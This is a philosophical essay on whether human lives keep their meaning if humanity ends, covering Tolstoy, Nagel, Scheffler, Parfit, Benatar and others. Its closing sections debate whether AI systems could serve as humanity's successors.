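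Craig does not think lasting for ever would be enough. He recalls a science-fiction story about an astronaut marooned on a bare rock in space with two vials, one of poison and one of a potion for immortality. The astronaut means to end his life but drinks the wrong one, and faces an endless, empty life. Craig concludes that a life needs both immortality and God to have ultimate meaning. In a piece on Biola University's website, he explains that, like Pascal, he wants to motivate people to search for God. He doesn't offer his conclusion as evidence that God exists.

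Without the theology, the argument is short:

- Everything people do will eventually leave no trace.
- Only what leaves a trace for ever matters.
- So nothing people do matters.

Tolstoy and Craig argue mostly that everything will vanish, and they are probably right. But the conclusion that this makes life meaningless also depends on the premise that only permanent things matter, which is much easier to doubt.

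### Nagel's replies

Thomas Nagel had answered arguments like this in his 1971 essay "The Absurd". One of his replies is that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then by the same reasoning nothing that will be true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our efforts won't matter then. A reader later quoted Nagel's essay to Craig, who responded in Reasonable Faith's *Is Life Absurd without God?* (2010).

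Craig finds Nagel's reply confused, and he has a point. "Matter" can mean "make a difference to what happens", and causes work only forwards in time. The teacher's lesson today can affect the future, but the state of the universe in a million years can't affect her lesson. Nagel's reply works better if "matter" means "be worth caring about". Craig then needs a reason to think that only permanent effects are worth caring about, and distinguishing the two senses of "matter" doesn't give him one.

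Nagel also asked how it would help if our efforts still mattered in a million years. If comforting a miserable pupil is worth nothing today, later effects can't make it worthwhile unless they are worth something themselves. Similarly, a life that is absurd if it lasts seventy years would be infinitely absurd if it lasted for ever. Craig agrees that endless life isn't enough for meaning, and says that Nagel has confused a necessary condition with a sufficient one. This is a fair defence of Craig's consistency, but it gives no reason to believe that immortality is necessary.

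Nagel's best reply is that reasons can stop within life, so death doesn't leave everything before it unjustified. A man takes aspirin because his head hurts, and he stops a child from touching a hot stove because it would burn her. Neither act needs a further purpose. If every reason did need another one beyond it, an endless series wouldn't help, since each reason would still depend on the next. Craig answers that his series of reasons ends with God, who is good enough to need no further justification. But since he allows that reasons can stop somewhere, he has to show that they can't stop at keeping a child from being hurt.

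Craig says it is ultimately insignificant who won the Second World War, since everything will end up cold and lifeless. He rejects the obvious reply, that good triumphed over evil, because he thinks there are no objective moral values without God. But that makes the ending irrelevant, because defeating the Nazis was objectively good if there are objective values and not otherwise, however long the universe lasts. Craig's real disagreement with Nagel is therefore about where value comes from rather than how long things last.

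Nagel still thought life was absurd, because people take their lives seriously but can always step back and doubt whatever they are serious about. He thought this would be just as true if they were immortal. The philosopher Rivka Weinberg is gloomier. Her *Replies to Critics* (2022) defends her article claiming that we have no ultimate meaning, can't get it, and should be very sad about this. Someone could share her sadness and still have every reason to keep the child away from the stove.

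### How permanence gets into the standard

Nagel's replies don't explain why a man as intelligent as Tolstoy would come to think that only permanent things matter. Trisel suggested an explanation in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* (2004). When Tolstoy was younger, he judged his efforts by whether he and the world were making progress, and by that standard he had done extremely well. Later, apparently without noticing, he added the condition that people must never forget his works, which no novel could meet, however good it was.

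According to Trisel, vague words such as "futile" can hide the extra condition that works must last forever. Since everything perishes eventually, "If my works will be destroyed, my efforts will have been futile" means that efforts are futile unless their products last forever. Fewer people would agree with this second version than with the first, which sounds like a sad fact. Trisel also imagines a god announcing that only everlasting works are significant. He expects people would reject this standard as unreasonable, and finds it ironic that some of them impose it on themselves.

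Trisel's most effective example is a girl who has fallen down a well and is in terrible pain. Her father has learned that humanity will end in two weeks, and he tells the people around him that there is no point in helping her. Trisel says they would look at him with disgust and pull her out. Helping her is obviously worthwhile even though neither she nor her rescuers will have left anything behind in two weeks, which is a direct counterexample to the premise that only permanent things matter.

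The philosopher Charles Hartshorne wrote that if humanity isn't immortal, our achievements will one day be exactly as if they had never been. Trisel answers that achievements are events, and nobody can change the fact that an event happened. The girl's rescuers will always have rescued her. Trisel also imagines a universe in which every essay disappears as soon as its author finishes it. Writing could still be worthwhile because it might clarify the author's thinking, and it would be entirely futile only if the thoughts disappeared too. Craig replies "so what?" to a similar point about past facts. He is right that an event doesn't become important merely by staying in the past. But the rescue was already important because of what it did for the girl, and the end of humanity can't change that.

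Trisel is less convincing about how people should choose their standards. He believes there are no objective standards of significance, and he recommends leaving out permanence partly because this benefits us. Craig could reply that a discouraging standard may still be correct.

Trisel also moves too quickly from wanting a trace that lasts for ever to wanting one that lasts a long time. He compares wanting an everlasting trace to trying to jump to the moon, and argues that nobody should be distressed at failing to do the impossible. But he also calls William Faulkner's wish to influence readers for thousands of years unrealistic, although Homer has done so. Many people hope for much less. Trisel concedes that researchers who die before finishing a vaccine want later people to complete it, and might think their work wasted if nobody could. Their project depends on people who come after them,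 but they haven't made permanence a standard for its success.

### Johnston's Ponzi scheme

If the teacher's work matters because of what it does for later people, it may seem to matter only if their lives are worth living, and that may depend on still later people in the same way. Mark Johnston described this problem in his 2014 review of *Death and the Afterlife* for Boston Review. At a dinner party, a mother had announced that people can't flourish unless they have children who flourish. Johnston reasoned that the last people on earth will have no children, so by her standard they won't flourish. Their parents then won't flourish either, and the same applies to every earlier generation, so her standard implies that nobody has ever flourished.

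Johnston calls such a requirement a "Ponzi condition", after the fraud in which a swindler pays early investors with money from later ones. In a piece for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, Danaher writes that an infinite stream of generations would have to "pay in". The human case would be worse than the fraud in one respect, because some early investors in a Ponzi scheme do make money, whereas on the mother's view even the earliest generations never had anything.

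Johnston isn't sure that Scheffler accepts the claim that leads to this result. Scheffler's afterlife conjecture rests on the idea that people need humanity to have a future. If this only requires another generation to exist, the collapse doesn't follow, because every generation except the last has what it needs. The collapse follows from a stronger claim, that the future must contain lives with value in them. Johnston finds it hard to accept the weaker claim and reject the stronger, because a worthless future would demoralise him as much as no future at all. He imagines Mafia-like families fighting across the galaxy, or people reduced to docile food for aliens, and a cancer researcher would find little comfort in having such descendants.

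In *Flourishing and Finitude*, Kauppinen calls the view that we need later generations simply to exist "Brute Afterlifism". He thinks it fits the little that Scheffler explicitly says about this. Kauppinen's own reply to Johnston is that the activities that give our lives meaning have aims that extend some generations ahead, but not forever. What happens after that doesn't determine whether we flourish, so we don't need an endless future.

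A horizon alone won't stop Johnston's argument, though. If the teacher needs the next three generations to flourish, and each of them needs the next three to flourish as well, the requirement still reaches the end of history. It stops earlier only if what she needs from later people is something they can have without successors of their own, as it often is. If a vaccine saves a girl from polio, she can run, go to school and grow old with her friends even if she belongs to the last generation, so the people who developed it did something worthwhile for her.

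Johnston himself avoids the collapse by pointing to goods that don't depend on the future. People enjoy food, conversation, music and raising children, and he thinks this joy is a proper response to those things whatever happens later. Helping people in distress also has value now. He concludes that even Scheffler's weaker claim seems false. That goes too far if it means that nothing depends on later people, because a century-long medical study plainly does. But the Ponzi argument works only if everything depends on them, so a few exceptions are enough to defeat it.

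### How much meaning a generation borrows

A simple formula makes the disagreement exact. It is an invented illustration, which neither Johnston nor Kauppinen uses. Let V(t) be the amount of meaning in the lives of generation t:

V(t) = a + b × V(t + 1)

Here a is the meaning a generation would have if nobody came after it, and b is the weight of the next generation's meaning. The last generation therefore has only a. The formula shows which assumptions lead to the collapse, although nobody can measure meaning this precisely and people in the same generation differ greatly.

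If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the last generation has 1, the one before it has 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the one before that has 1.75. Further back, the figures approach a/(1 − b), which is 2. The table compares this with larger values of b, keeping a at 1:

| Generations still to come | b = 0.5 | b = 0.9 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.71 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 6.86 | 11 |
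| 50 | 2.00 | 9.95 | 51 |
| Endless | 2 | 10 | no limit |

When b is 0.9, the last generation has only a tenth of the meaning it would have had with an endless future, which is the kind of loss Scheffler feared. But a generation with fifty more to come, over about 1,500 years, has more than 99% of the meaning an endless future would give it. So meaning can depend a great deal on later generations without depending noticeably on whether humanity lasts for ever.

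If a is 0, the last generation has nothing, the one before it has b times nothing, and so on back to the beginning. This is Johnston's collapse, and it happens however large b is. The mother at the dinner party might say that her own life is full of good things, but that they count only if her children flourish. Her view also makes a equal to 0, because a generation with nobody after it would have nothing.

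An endless history doesn't guarantee any meaning when a is 0. If b is also 1, the formula implies only that each generation has as much meaning as the next, which would be true whether they all had plenty or none. Nagel made the same point about endless chains of reasons.

The last column may explain part of what troubled Tolstoy. If the next generation's meaning counts in full, any finite history has infinitely less meaning than an endless one. But a finite history can still have meaning, and a generation followed by fifty more would have 51 times as much as the final one.

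Of the claims about legacy, humanity's eventual end most threatens the claim that legacy is the whole of meaning. If the things people pass on are valuable only for what their heirs will pass on in turn, then a equals 0 under this claim. Its defenders could say instead that a chemistry lesson is good for the pupil who understands it, but then something besides legacy has value. The more modest claim that legacy adds meaning is safe, because it allows a to be positive.

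### Alvy Singer's homework

In *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding, and his mother takes him to a doctor. She objects that he is in Brooklyn, and Brooklyn is not expanding. The doctor adds that the end of the universe is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks the scene is funny partly because of a nagging sense that Alvy may have a point. If the end of human life soon after our own deaths would make many things matter less to us, it is hard to explain why its more distant end doesn't do the same.

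Scheffler isn't sure there is a reason. He takes it as a fact that most people stay calm about the remote end, and guesses that they don't know how to think about billions of years, because they judge what matters on a much smaller scale. If that were the whole explanation, it would be uncomfortable, because Alvy might be the only one who understood the situation.

The formula suggests a better explanation. As long as b is below 1, an end a million generations away takes almost nothing from the present generation. The same is true of most individual projects. Suppose a cure for cancer takes a century to find and helps people for another thousand years. An end in thirty years would ruin that project, but an end in a billion years would not affect it. So people can be right to stay calm about the remote end, even if they can't imagine it.

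How far ahead people need to look depends on how much weight they give to later generations. Trisel quotes the economist Lester Thurow, speaking at a symposium where someone had compared the earth's 4.5 billion years to one flight around the world. Thurow said he didn't care whether man was on the plane for another eight feet or another three trips around the earth. Eight feet of that flight is about 270 years, or nine generations. If b is 0.5, a generation with nine more to come already has 99.9% of the meaning it would have with an endless future, so Thurow's indifference makes sense. But it has only about 65% if b is 0.9, in which case the difference should have mattered to him.

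Johnston asks whether Alvy would seem so silly for refusing to do his homework if his book had proved that the universe would break apart in six months. He would not, but homework is a misleading example because a boy does it mainly for the sake of his own later life, and Alvy would be dead in six months. If the end came only after Alvy had lived to old age, he could still use what he learned, as Wolf pointed out. He would have a better excuse for refusing to plant an avenue of oaks, since the trees would mainly benefit people who lived after him.

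Wolf and Craig both resist the idea that the timing of humanity's end matters so much, but they draw opposite conclusions. Craig thinks that without God even a remote end already removes all ultimate meaning, while Wolf thinks that even a near end would leave plenty worth doing. If b lies between 0 and 1, a near end removes more meaning than Wolf's remarks about Alvy suggest, and a remote end removes far less than Craig believes.

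Johnston agrees with the doctor, who tells Alvy that people have to try to enjoy themselves while they are here. He thinks Alvy's real problem is that he is joyless, and so can't appreciate how much joy there has already been. Tolstoy's family and writing had also stopped giving him pleasure. He believed this was because he had seen the truth, but it is at least as likely that he found the argument so convincing because he had already lost that pleasure.

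If later generations matter less to our own lives the more distant they are, then the reason for protecting the future that Scheffler hoped to add to moral duty also weakens with distance. Johnston points out that each person's self-regarding reason to want humanity to continue might extend only a few generations past her death. That reason would give her no objection to global warming becoming disastrous in five hundred years. To object, she would have to care about strangers whose lives will make no difference to the meaning of her own.

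## What else would be lost if humanity ended

Suppose Wolf is right that the last generation can lead lives as meaningful as anyone's. Suppose also that nobody dies early and that the chemistry teacher's life keeps all its meaning. Many people would still think it terrible that humanity was ending. If they are right, the end must be bad for some reason other than its effect on the meaning of present lives, and it is not obvious what that reason is or whom the end is bad for.

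Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too young. Deaths alone therefore can't explain what would be lost if humanity ended. The difference seems to be that if humanity survives, other people will outlive those who die.

Torres sorts views about extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad, so a peaceful end that everyone had chosen would be no loss. On further-loss views, extinction is also bad because everything that would have come afterwards is lost. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

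### Parfit's comparison

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. He expects most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater.

If only deaths count, the majority is right that a war killing 99% of people would make a bigger difference than killing the last 1% as well. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and a war that killed everyone would kill 80 million more. But those 80 million could have rebuilt civilisation, and Parfit expected the earth to stay habitable for at least another billion years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that the future could hold ten million billion human lives, more than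 a million for every person now alive.

In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) compares two accounts Parfit gave of what the second war would destroy. A classical utilitarian would point to the happiness future people would have had. Others would point to what the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods" (the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world), and would add that the highest achievements in these are still to come.

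The utilitarian account assumes that adding a happy person makes the world better. Many people doubt this. Few would say that a couple who decide against a third child have made the world worse, however happy the child would have been. The philosopher John Broome calls this view the "intuition of neutrality". If it is correct, a billion years without people would not be bad merely because happy people would not exist. The other account doesn't need the assumption, since a person could want physics to advance without wanting there to be more physicists.

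Judging futures by their total happiness also gives strange results. According to Queen's University's summary of his paper, Owen Clifton reports the objection that a dystopia may contain more happiness overall than a utopia. For example, a trillion people with one unit of happiness each have twice as much in total as ten billion people with fifty units each. Yet only the loss of the utopia seems like a disaster.

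### How people judge the comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction on 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. They lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% to make recovery seem more plausible, and replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. When participants ranked the three outcomes, a large majority in nearly every group ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Those participants then said which difference was greater. The researchers also tested 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause.

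Different participants read different versions of the question. The table gives the percentage who thought that the step from 80% to 100% made the greater difference:

| Version | British | American | Oxford students | Risk reducers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile | 47 | 29 | – | – |
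| People die, with a reminder of long-term consequences | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants reach a utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit predicted the public's answer correctly. Schubert and his colleagues think that people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term future. The zebra result fits this explanation, because people presumably feel less for each dead zebra and so focus more on the loss of the species. The result for the sterility version fits less well, since the rise among Americans was not statistically significant.

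The reminder favoured one of the answers, because participants read that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived and would have none otherwise. Still, half of the British and most of the Americans who read it thought the first 80% made the greater difference. In the utopia version, participants read about a future without war, crime and sadness, and also that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Their answers therefore can't show whether they minded the lost happiness or the lost culture.

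Scheffler's infertility scenario closely resembles the version in which everyone becomes sterile. If people thought that most of what they do depends on later generations, they should have judged the step to total sterility to be much worse than the other step, because only total sterility ends humanity. Most participants did not. This is only weak evidence against Scheffler, because they may have been thinking of all the people who wanted children and couldn't have them.

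When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans directly for reasons, participants most strongly endorsed the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The first is close to Sidgwick's ideal goods, while someone with an equivalence view could accept the last. Another American sample ranked preventing extinction sixth out of eight public priorities, behind reducing homelessness and improving law and order. In the first sample, the typical participant put the chance of extinction within a hundred years at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it should be the top priority. Someone who shared Parfit's view of the stakes would hardly set the threshold that high.

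### Whether extinction would wrong anyone

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns approaches the subject through contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed. It holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that someone could reasonably reject. People reject a principle on their own behalf, by pointing to how it would burden them. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), she considers four possible objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them.

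She accepts only the objections about existing people. Someone who is never conceived has no point of view from which to reject anything, and civilisation is not a person. On this account, killing everyone painlessly in their sleep would be wrong, since each would lose the rest of their life. Secretly sterilising everyone would also be wrong. But if everyone freely decided to have no children, and nobody suffered as a result, the end of humanity would wrong nobody.

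One could reply that most people are glad to be alive. Parfit thought that being brought into existence can benefit a person, even though never existing would not have been worse for her. But if this gave possible people some claim to that benefit, every couple would owe an explanation to the countless children they never had, which is hard to believe.

Even if Finneron-Burns is right, extinction could still be a great loss. Scanlon meant his theory to cover what people owe to each other, and he allowed that other things have value. If a man buys the only score of an unknown symphony and burns it, he may break no obligation to anyone, but something valuable is lost.

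David Benatar, in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), argues that humanity's end would be an improvement. He claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to miss it. He infers that never existing has an advantage over existing and no disadvantage, so coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar concludes that people should stop having children. He does not recommend killing anyone, because people who already exist have an interest in continuing to live.

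Benatar defends the asymmetry by arguing that it explains common judgements. People think it wrong to conceive a child who is certain to suffer terribly, but not wrong to choose not to conceive a happy one. Contractualism explains this more simply, because only the suffering child would exist to complain. It doesn't have to assume that an absence of pain can be good when it is good for nobody. Benatar's asymmetry also implies that a life of eighty happy years with a single pinprick would be a harm. He accepts this, but it is a good reason to doubt the asymmetry.

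Benatar admits that the last people would suffer, since they would grow old with few or no younger people to help them. He answers that some generation will face this whenever humanity ends, so having more children only delays the problem. He allows that a gradual decline might do less harm than a sudden stop to births. As a rough illustration, if each generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would become about eight million after ten generations, so a thousand times fewer people would grow old without younger people to help them. But nearly eight billion more people would have been born in the meantime, and Benatar thinks that each of those births would have done harm.

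### Whether a later end is better

Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that humanity will end at some time, and that from an impersonal point of view it doesn't matter whether this happens sooner or later. A longer history would contain more people, but that makes it better only if the number of people who ever live matters. Some generation has to be last, so a delay only changes which generation goes through the end. Lenman also denies that human history has a natural plot that an early end would cut short.

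Lenman thinks people are still right to care, for more local reasons. They want successors who will remember them and use their work, and this wish can be part of a good life. The teacher has such a reason to hope for another few generations, and a teacher in the year 2500 will have a similar reason to hope for the next few after her. Neither needs a view about how long history should last. Lenman also thinks this concern has limits, since it would be wrong to bring many people into lives of suffering just to have successors.

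Lenman's case is strong against someone who accepts the intuition of neutrality and cares only about welfare, but weaker against someone who cares about the ideal goods. If humanity had died out in 1500, nobody would have discovered evolution or the structure of atoms, and a person of any generation can regret that.

Toby Handfield agrees that the main reasons to delay extinction are partial, and thinks they come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects the impartial reasons to reverse eventually and favour ending the species, as they might if conditions became so bad that most new lives were not worth living. The last people could then face a tragic choice between their duties to each other and an impartial duty to let humanity end.

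### Humanity as something to preserve

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity itself has final value, much as a natural wonder or a great work of art does, and that anyone who recognises such value in something has reason to sustain it. This reason doesn't depend on counting happy lives. Humanity would survive the war that kills 99% of people but not the one that kills everyone, so Frick can agree with Parfit that there is a special loss in the last 1%. His view doesn't require people to have as many children as possible, since a population of a hundred million would keep humanity going just as ten billion would.

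Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects that any value beyond the welfare of future people will sometimes conflict with their welfare. Suppose humanity could last another thousand years only if everyone born in that time led a life slightly worse than not existing. If humanity's final value could justify this, those people would suffer for the sake of a species. But it is unclear how much weight that value has if it could never justify any misery. Fanciullo thinks that views like Frick's can't settle these conflicts plausibly, and he prefers to rely on welfare alone.

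Frick's defenders can fairly reply that nobody should preserve a painting by making its guards miserable for life, but that this doesn't prove the painting is worthless. Similarly, humanity's value might count only when future people would have decent lives. That would also explain why losing a dystopia seems much less terrible than losing a utopia.

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a more general attachment to what already exists, which he called "a bias in favor of existing value". Suppose the teacher's town has an old mill worth five units of value. The council can keep it and build another worth five, or demolish it and build a replacement worth ten. The town ends up with ten units either way, so someone who cares only about the total would have no preference. Cohen would keep the old mill. He thought that people value particular things, and not merely the amount of value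 those things contain. If humanity disappeared and other creatures or machines led equally good lives in its place, someone who shared Cohen's bias would still mourn humanity.

Scheffler applied a similar idea to the future in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). He distinguishes four kinds of reasons to care what happens to later generations. First, people love humanity. Second, they have an interest in having successors because their own activities depend on them. Third, they want the things they value to last, which requires someone to look after those things. The fourth is reciprocity, since later generations help give present lives their point and present people can give them decent conditions in return. Scheffler thinks these reasons move people more than any theory about which total population would be best. Although we can't yet be attached to people who don't exist, we are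 attached to humanity and to practices that only they can continue.

Hilary Greaves, reviewing the book, found the reason of interest "somewhat grotesque" if it means self-interest. Quadrillions of people may never get to live, and it seems petty to mind this because one's own work would feel less worthwhile. This is a good objection to relying on interest alone, but it doesn't apply to the reason of love. A father who fears for his daughter's life might know that he would be lonely without her, but that needn't be why he wants her to live.

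Scheffler's reasons for caring about humanity's survival depend on people's existing attachments, so someone who felt no attachment to humanity or its practices would have little reason of this kind to care. Frick's approach avoids this problem. Knutzen objects that if what matters is preserving what people value now, each generation might be content for culture never to change again. Scheffler allows that some people value progress, but progress has no special place in his account of why extinction is bad.

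### An unfinished cathedral and a concert

Knutzen starts from a remark by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wrote in 1978 that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, partly because some of its long-term endeavours were incomplete. Some of these have a goal that people can get closer to reaching, such as science's goal of a systematic understanding of nature. Art doesn't seem to have a goal of this kind. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the Lascaux caves that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. People can hope that art continues, but it makes little sense to hope that somebody completes it.

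Science is like a cathedral in that it can be left unfinished. Builders began Cologne Cathedral in 1248 and had the choir ready for worship by 1322, but work stopped in the sixteenth century and the towers weren't finished until 1880. Art is more like a concert, which is meant to end. If the power fails during the last movement, the audience misses that movement but has still heard the others.

If humanity had died out in 1700, the masons who built the choir would already have given people a place to worship for nearly four centuries. The masons who worked on the south tower would have lost more, because their work was mostly for a tower that nobody would ever build. If later events can affect how meaningful a finished life was, extinction could have made these masons' lives somewhat less meaningful than they would otherwise have been. It would have done this mainly by preventing a gain in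 meaning, since they would still have done their work well.

Knutzen compares a shared achievement to a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes. Only one runner crosses the line, but the whole team wins, including runners who died long before. On this view, if physicists one day find a single theory of all the forces of nature, Isaac Newton will share in that success. Extinction before then would deprive him of that share, though he would still have discovered the law of gravitation. Knutzen also values progress towards a goal, not only its completion, which matters because science may be impossible to complete.

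The teacher's legacy contains both kinds of activity. Her pupils enjoyed finding out why salt dissolves, and that lesson was complete by the end of the afternoon. A former pupil spent his career on a dementia treatment, which was part of an unfinished project. Feeding the hungry and ending injustice are unfinished too, but Knutzen denies that such tasks are reasons for humanity to continue, since they are reasons to treat people well if there are people. Wanting to know whether there is intelligent life elsewhere could be a reason for there to be people at all.

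Knutzen argues more broadly that progress can make humanity's history meaningful as a whole. He asks us to imagine that in a million years culture has stopped developing, although people still have friends, make art and think about physics. Their individual lives could be full of meaning, but he thinks history would by then have lost the meaning that comes from progress. He also thinks a great discovery would make the future more meaningful even if it left people's welfare unchanged.

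Knutzen raises a good objection to his own view. If people around the world held up lights to form a beautiful pattern visible only from space, and nobody ever saw it or gained anything from taking part, the exercise would be pointless. A pattern of progress across history might be equally pointless. Knutzen answers that people take part in science, care about it and find meaning in it. They do, but that makes it harder to tell whether the history has meaning of its own or merely contains many meaningful lives. Holding welfare fixed doesn't settle this, because a great discovery would still add meaning to the lives of the people who made it.

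If history as a whole can have meaning, its ending might matter more than its other parts. The philosopher Joshua Seachris has argued that people who ask about the meaning of life want a narrative that makes sense of it, and that a narrative's ending affects how we should regard everything before it. A history that ends with a dead universe could then seem futile from the start. Trisel discusses this argument in his 2016 paper on human extinction and narrative endings, and denies that the certainty of extinction makes life meaningless.

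Endings have this power in a detective novel because the author wrote the earlier scenes to set up the solution, but nobody planned the teacher's Tuesday lesson to set up humanity's last year. Even in fiction, a bleak ending doesn't make a story meaningless, as *King Lear* shows.

How humanity ends could still matter in a more limited way. Suppose two histories are the same until 2300, when births stop. In one, the last people share what they have and look after each other until the end. In the other, they fight over the remaining food. The first is plainly better, but mostly for the people living then, and the difference hardly affects a lesson on salt three centuries earlier. It matters more to someone who spent her life campaigning against nuclear weapons. If the last people destroy each other with those weapons, she failed at what she most wanted to achieve, although she may have given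 several generations time to live out their lives.

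## Whether artificial successors could carry on a human legacy

AI systems that outlasted us could in principle continue some of what humanity's end would interrupt. They might finish the physicists' theory, sing the choir's music and read the chemistry teacher's history of the mills. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that machines would inherit human culture and surpass us. In *Robot* (1999), he called these machines our progeny and wrote that we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute. If he was right, people could leave a lasting legacy even if no humans were left to receive it.

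### Danaher's argument for artificial offspring

Danaher argues that creating such successors, which he calls "artificial offspring", could make our own lives more meaningful. His model is Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who builds himself a daughter named Lal. The argument has five steps:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support whatever gives our lives meaning.
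3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Creating artificial offspring is more likely to secure a collective afterlife of the right kind than having biological children is.
5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

Like Scheffler's, this argument is about the lives of people alive now. They don't have to live to see the robots, as long as humanity commits itself to creating them and will probably succeed. Danaher claims only that we have a reason to do this, and that other obligations might outweigh that reason. He doesn't want people to stop having children.

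The first step comes from Scheffler. The fourth, which is the most contentious, combines the claims that robots could count as a collective afterlife and that they might be a better one than human descendants.

To support the first claim, Danaher returns to the infertility scenario. People in it despair although nobody they know will die early, so what they need from later generations can't be a parent's tie to a child. He infers that shared genes don't matter either. A robot could live a life roughly like ours in the ways that do matter, with similar ways of thinking, similar values, and a willingness to preserve and build on our knowledge, art and traditions.

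For the second claim, Danaher points out that robots could be tireless researchers who rarely give in to temptation. They wouldn't need oxygen or water and could survive voyages between stars, so they could leave before the sun makes the earth uninhabitable. Nobody would have to go through pregnancy to make them, and they needn't inherit painful diseases. Danaher isn't sure that a longer future adds meaning, or that Benatar is right to think coming into existence is a harm. But since either might be true, he prefers the kind of offspring that would do better if it were.

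The fourth step is a claim about probability, and it is weaker than it looks. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity has an 80% chance of lasting another thousand years without robots. If we build robots that have an independent 50% chance of lasting that long, the chance that at least one of the two survives is 90%. But if building them carries a 15% risk of destroying both, the chance falls to 85% of 90%, or 76.5%, which is lower than the 80% without robots. Danaher treats dangerous robots as a drawback to weigh against the benefits, and advises care. In this example, though, any risk above about 11% would make the fourth step false.

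### Whether shared values and projects are enough

The infertility scenario removes all future humans along with every feature they would have had, so it can't show which of those features people would miss. Someone who cares about the human species and someone who cares only about its projects would both be dismayed, so their dismay doesn't show that genes are irrelevant.

Danaher tries to separate the two by changing the doomsday scenario. In his version, the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, and a meteor or a computer virus will wipe them out thirty days after you die. He thinks this would cause as much despair as the original scenario. He gives no evidence that other people would react as he does, and even if they did, their despair would show only that robot successors are better than none, not that they are as good as human ones.

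A more revealing test would be to tell the last generation in the infertile world that robots like Data will come after them. Scheffler imagined robots looking after these people in their old age and thought they would despair anyway, but his robots had no projects of their own. If the robots loved novels, the novelist might well start writing again. The historian of Bulgaria would have readers too. But the cancer researcher, who is Scheffler's main example, would gain almost nothing, because robots don't get cancer. So many human projects could lose their point even if our successors shared our values.

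Danaher's definition of a collective afterlife is also very broad, since it includes human-like beings anywhere in the universe, even if they have no connection with us. If astronomers discovered a planet of creatures with interests much like ours, the infertile world would already have a collective afterlife by this definition. That might be some comfort, but the choir member would still have nobody to take over her music. Danaher adds that the better kinds of collective afterlife continue our valuable projects, which seems to be most of what the choir member wanted.

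In a note, he explains that it is very important to his argument that the artificial successors' abilities lie within or only slightly beyond the normal human range. Otherwise they might stop caring about our projects. His argument therefore doesn't support people who hope to hand the future to minds millions of times more capable than ours.

This requirement is in some tension with the advantages Danaher lists. A being that never ages, feels no hunger and need not feel pain differs from us in ways that affect what we value. Scheffler has argued that many of our values make sense only for vulnerable creatures. Danaher replies that robots could still suffer accidents, attacks or a loss of power, and that pursuing knowledge, art and the relief of suffering doesn't require a biological body. The second point seems right about mathematics but less convincing about nursing, which consists of looking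 after bodies.

Danaher's treatment of consciousness is the least satisfactory part of the argument. He says we can't know for certain that any other human is conscious, and we infer it from how people behave. He concludes that if robots behaved as though they had feelings, we should accept that they did. On his account, the possibility that they feel nothing should worry us no more than the possibility that all future humans will feel nothing.

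But we have more than behaviour to go on with other people. Each of us is conscious and has a human brain, and other people have brains of the same kind. Current AI systems have also learned from vast amounts of human writing about joy and pain, so they could describe these feelings convincingly whether or not they had them. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller proposes a stricter test, which is to attribute experiences like ours to a creature if it behaves as we do because of similar processes in its mind. By that test, talking to a robot would not be enough to tell whether it was conscious.

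### Whether AIs are literally our descendants

The economist Robin Hanson thinks AIs are literally our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals living alongside them, even similar ones, and to indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks people who fear future AIs have mistaken descendants for rivals.

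Hanson relies on a general theory of selection that covers more than genes. If something tends to cause similar things to exist later, and those things have the same tendency, they are its descendants, whether or not they share DNA. A novelist's descendants include her novel and the books of anyone it influenced. If someone kicks a pebble and it sets others moving, Hanson counts even those pebbles as the person's descendants, although they have little in common with the person and soon come to rest. He thinks descendants deserve more indulgence if they inherit more of our features, need our support more, do less harm to our other descendants and are more likely to spread. Advanced AIs seem to him to meet these standards well, because they are inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can.

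He is right that people can have descendants through culture. The former pupil who explains chemical bonds in the teacher's words is her descendant in this sense. But one reader commented on the post that broadening the word "descendant" doesn't show why anyone should care about AI descendants. Another pointed out that people rarely value descendants just for being descendants. They love particular people, and they care about humanity because its members share certain traits, such as the capacity for human experience.

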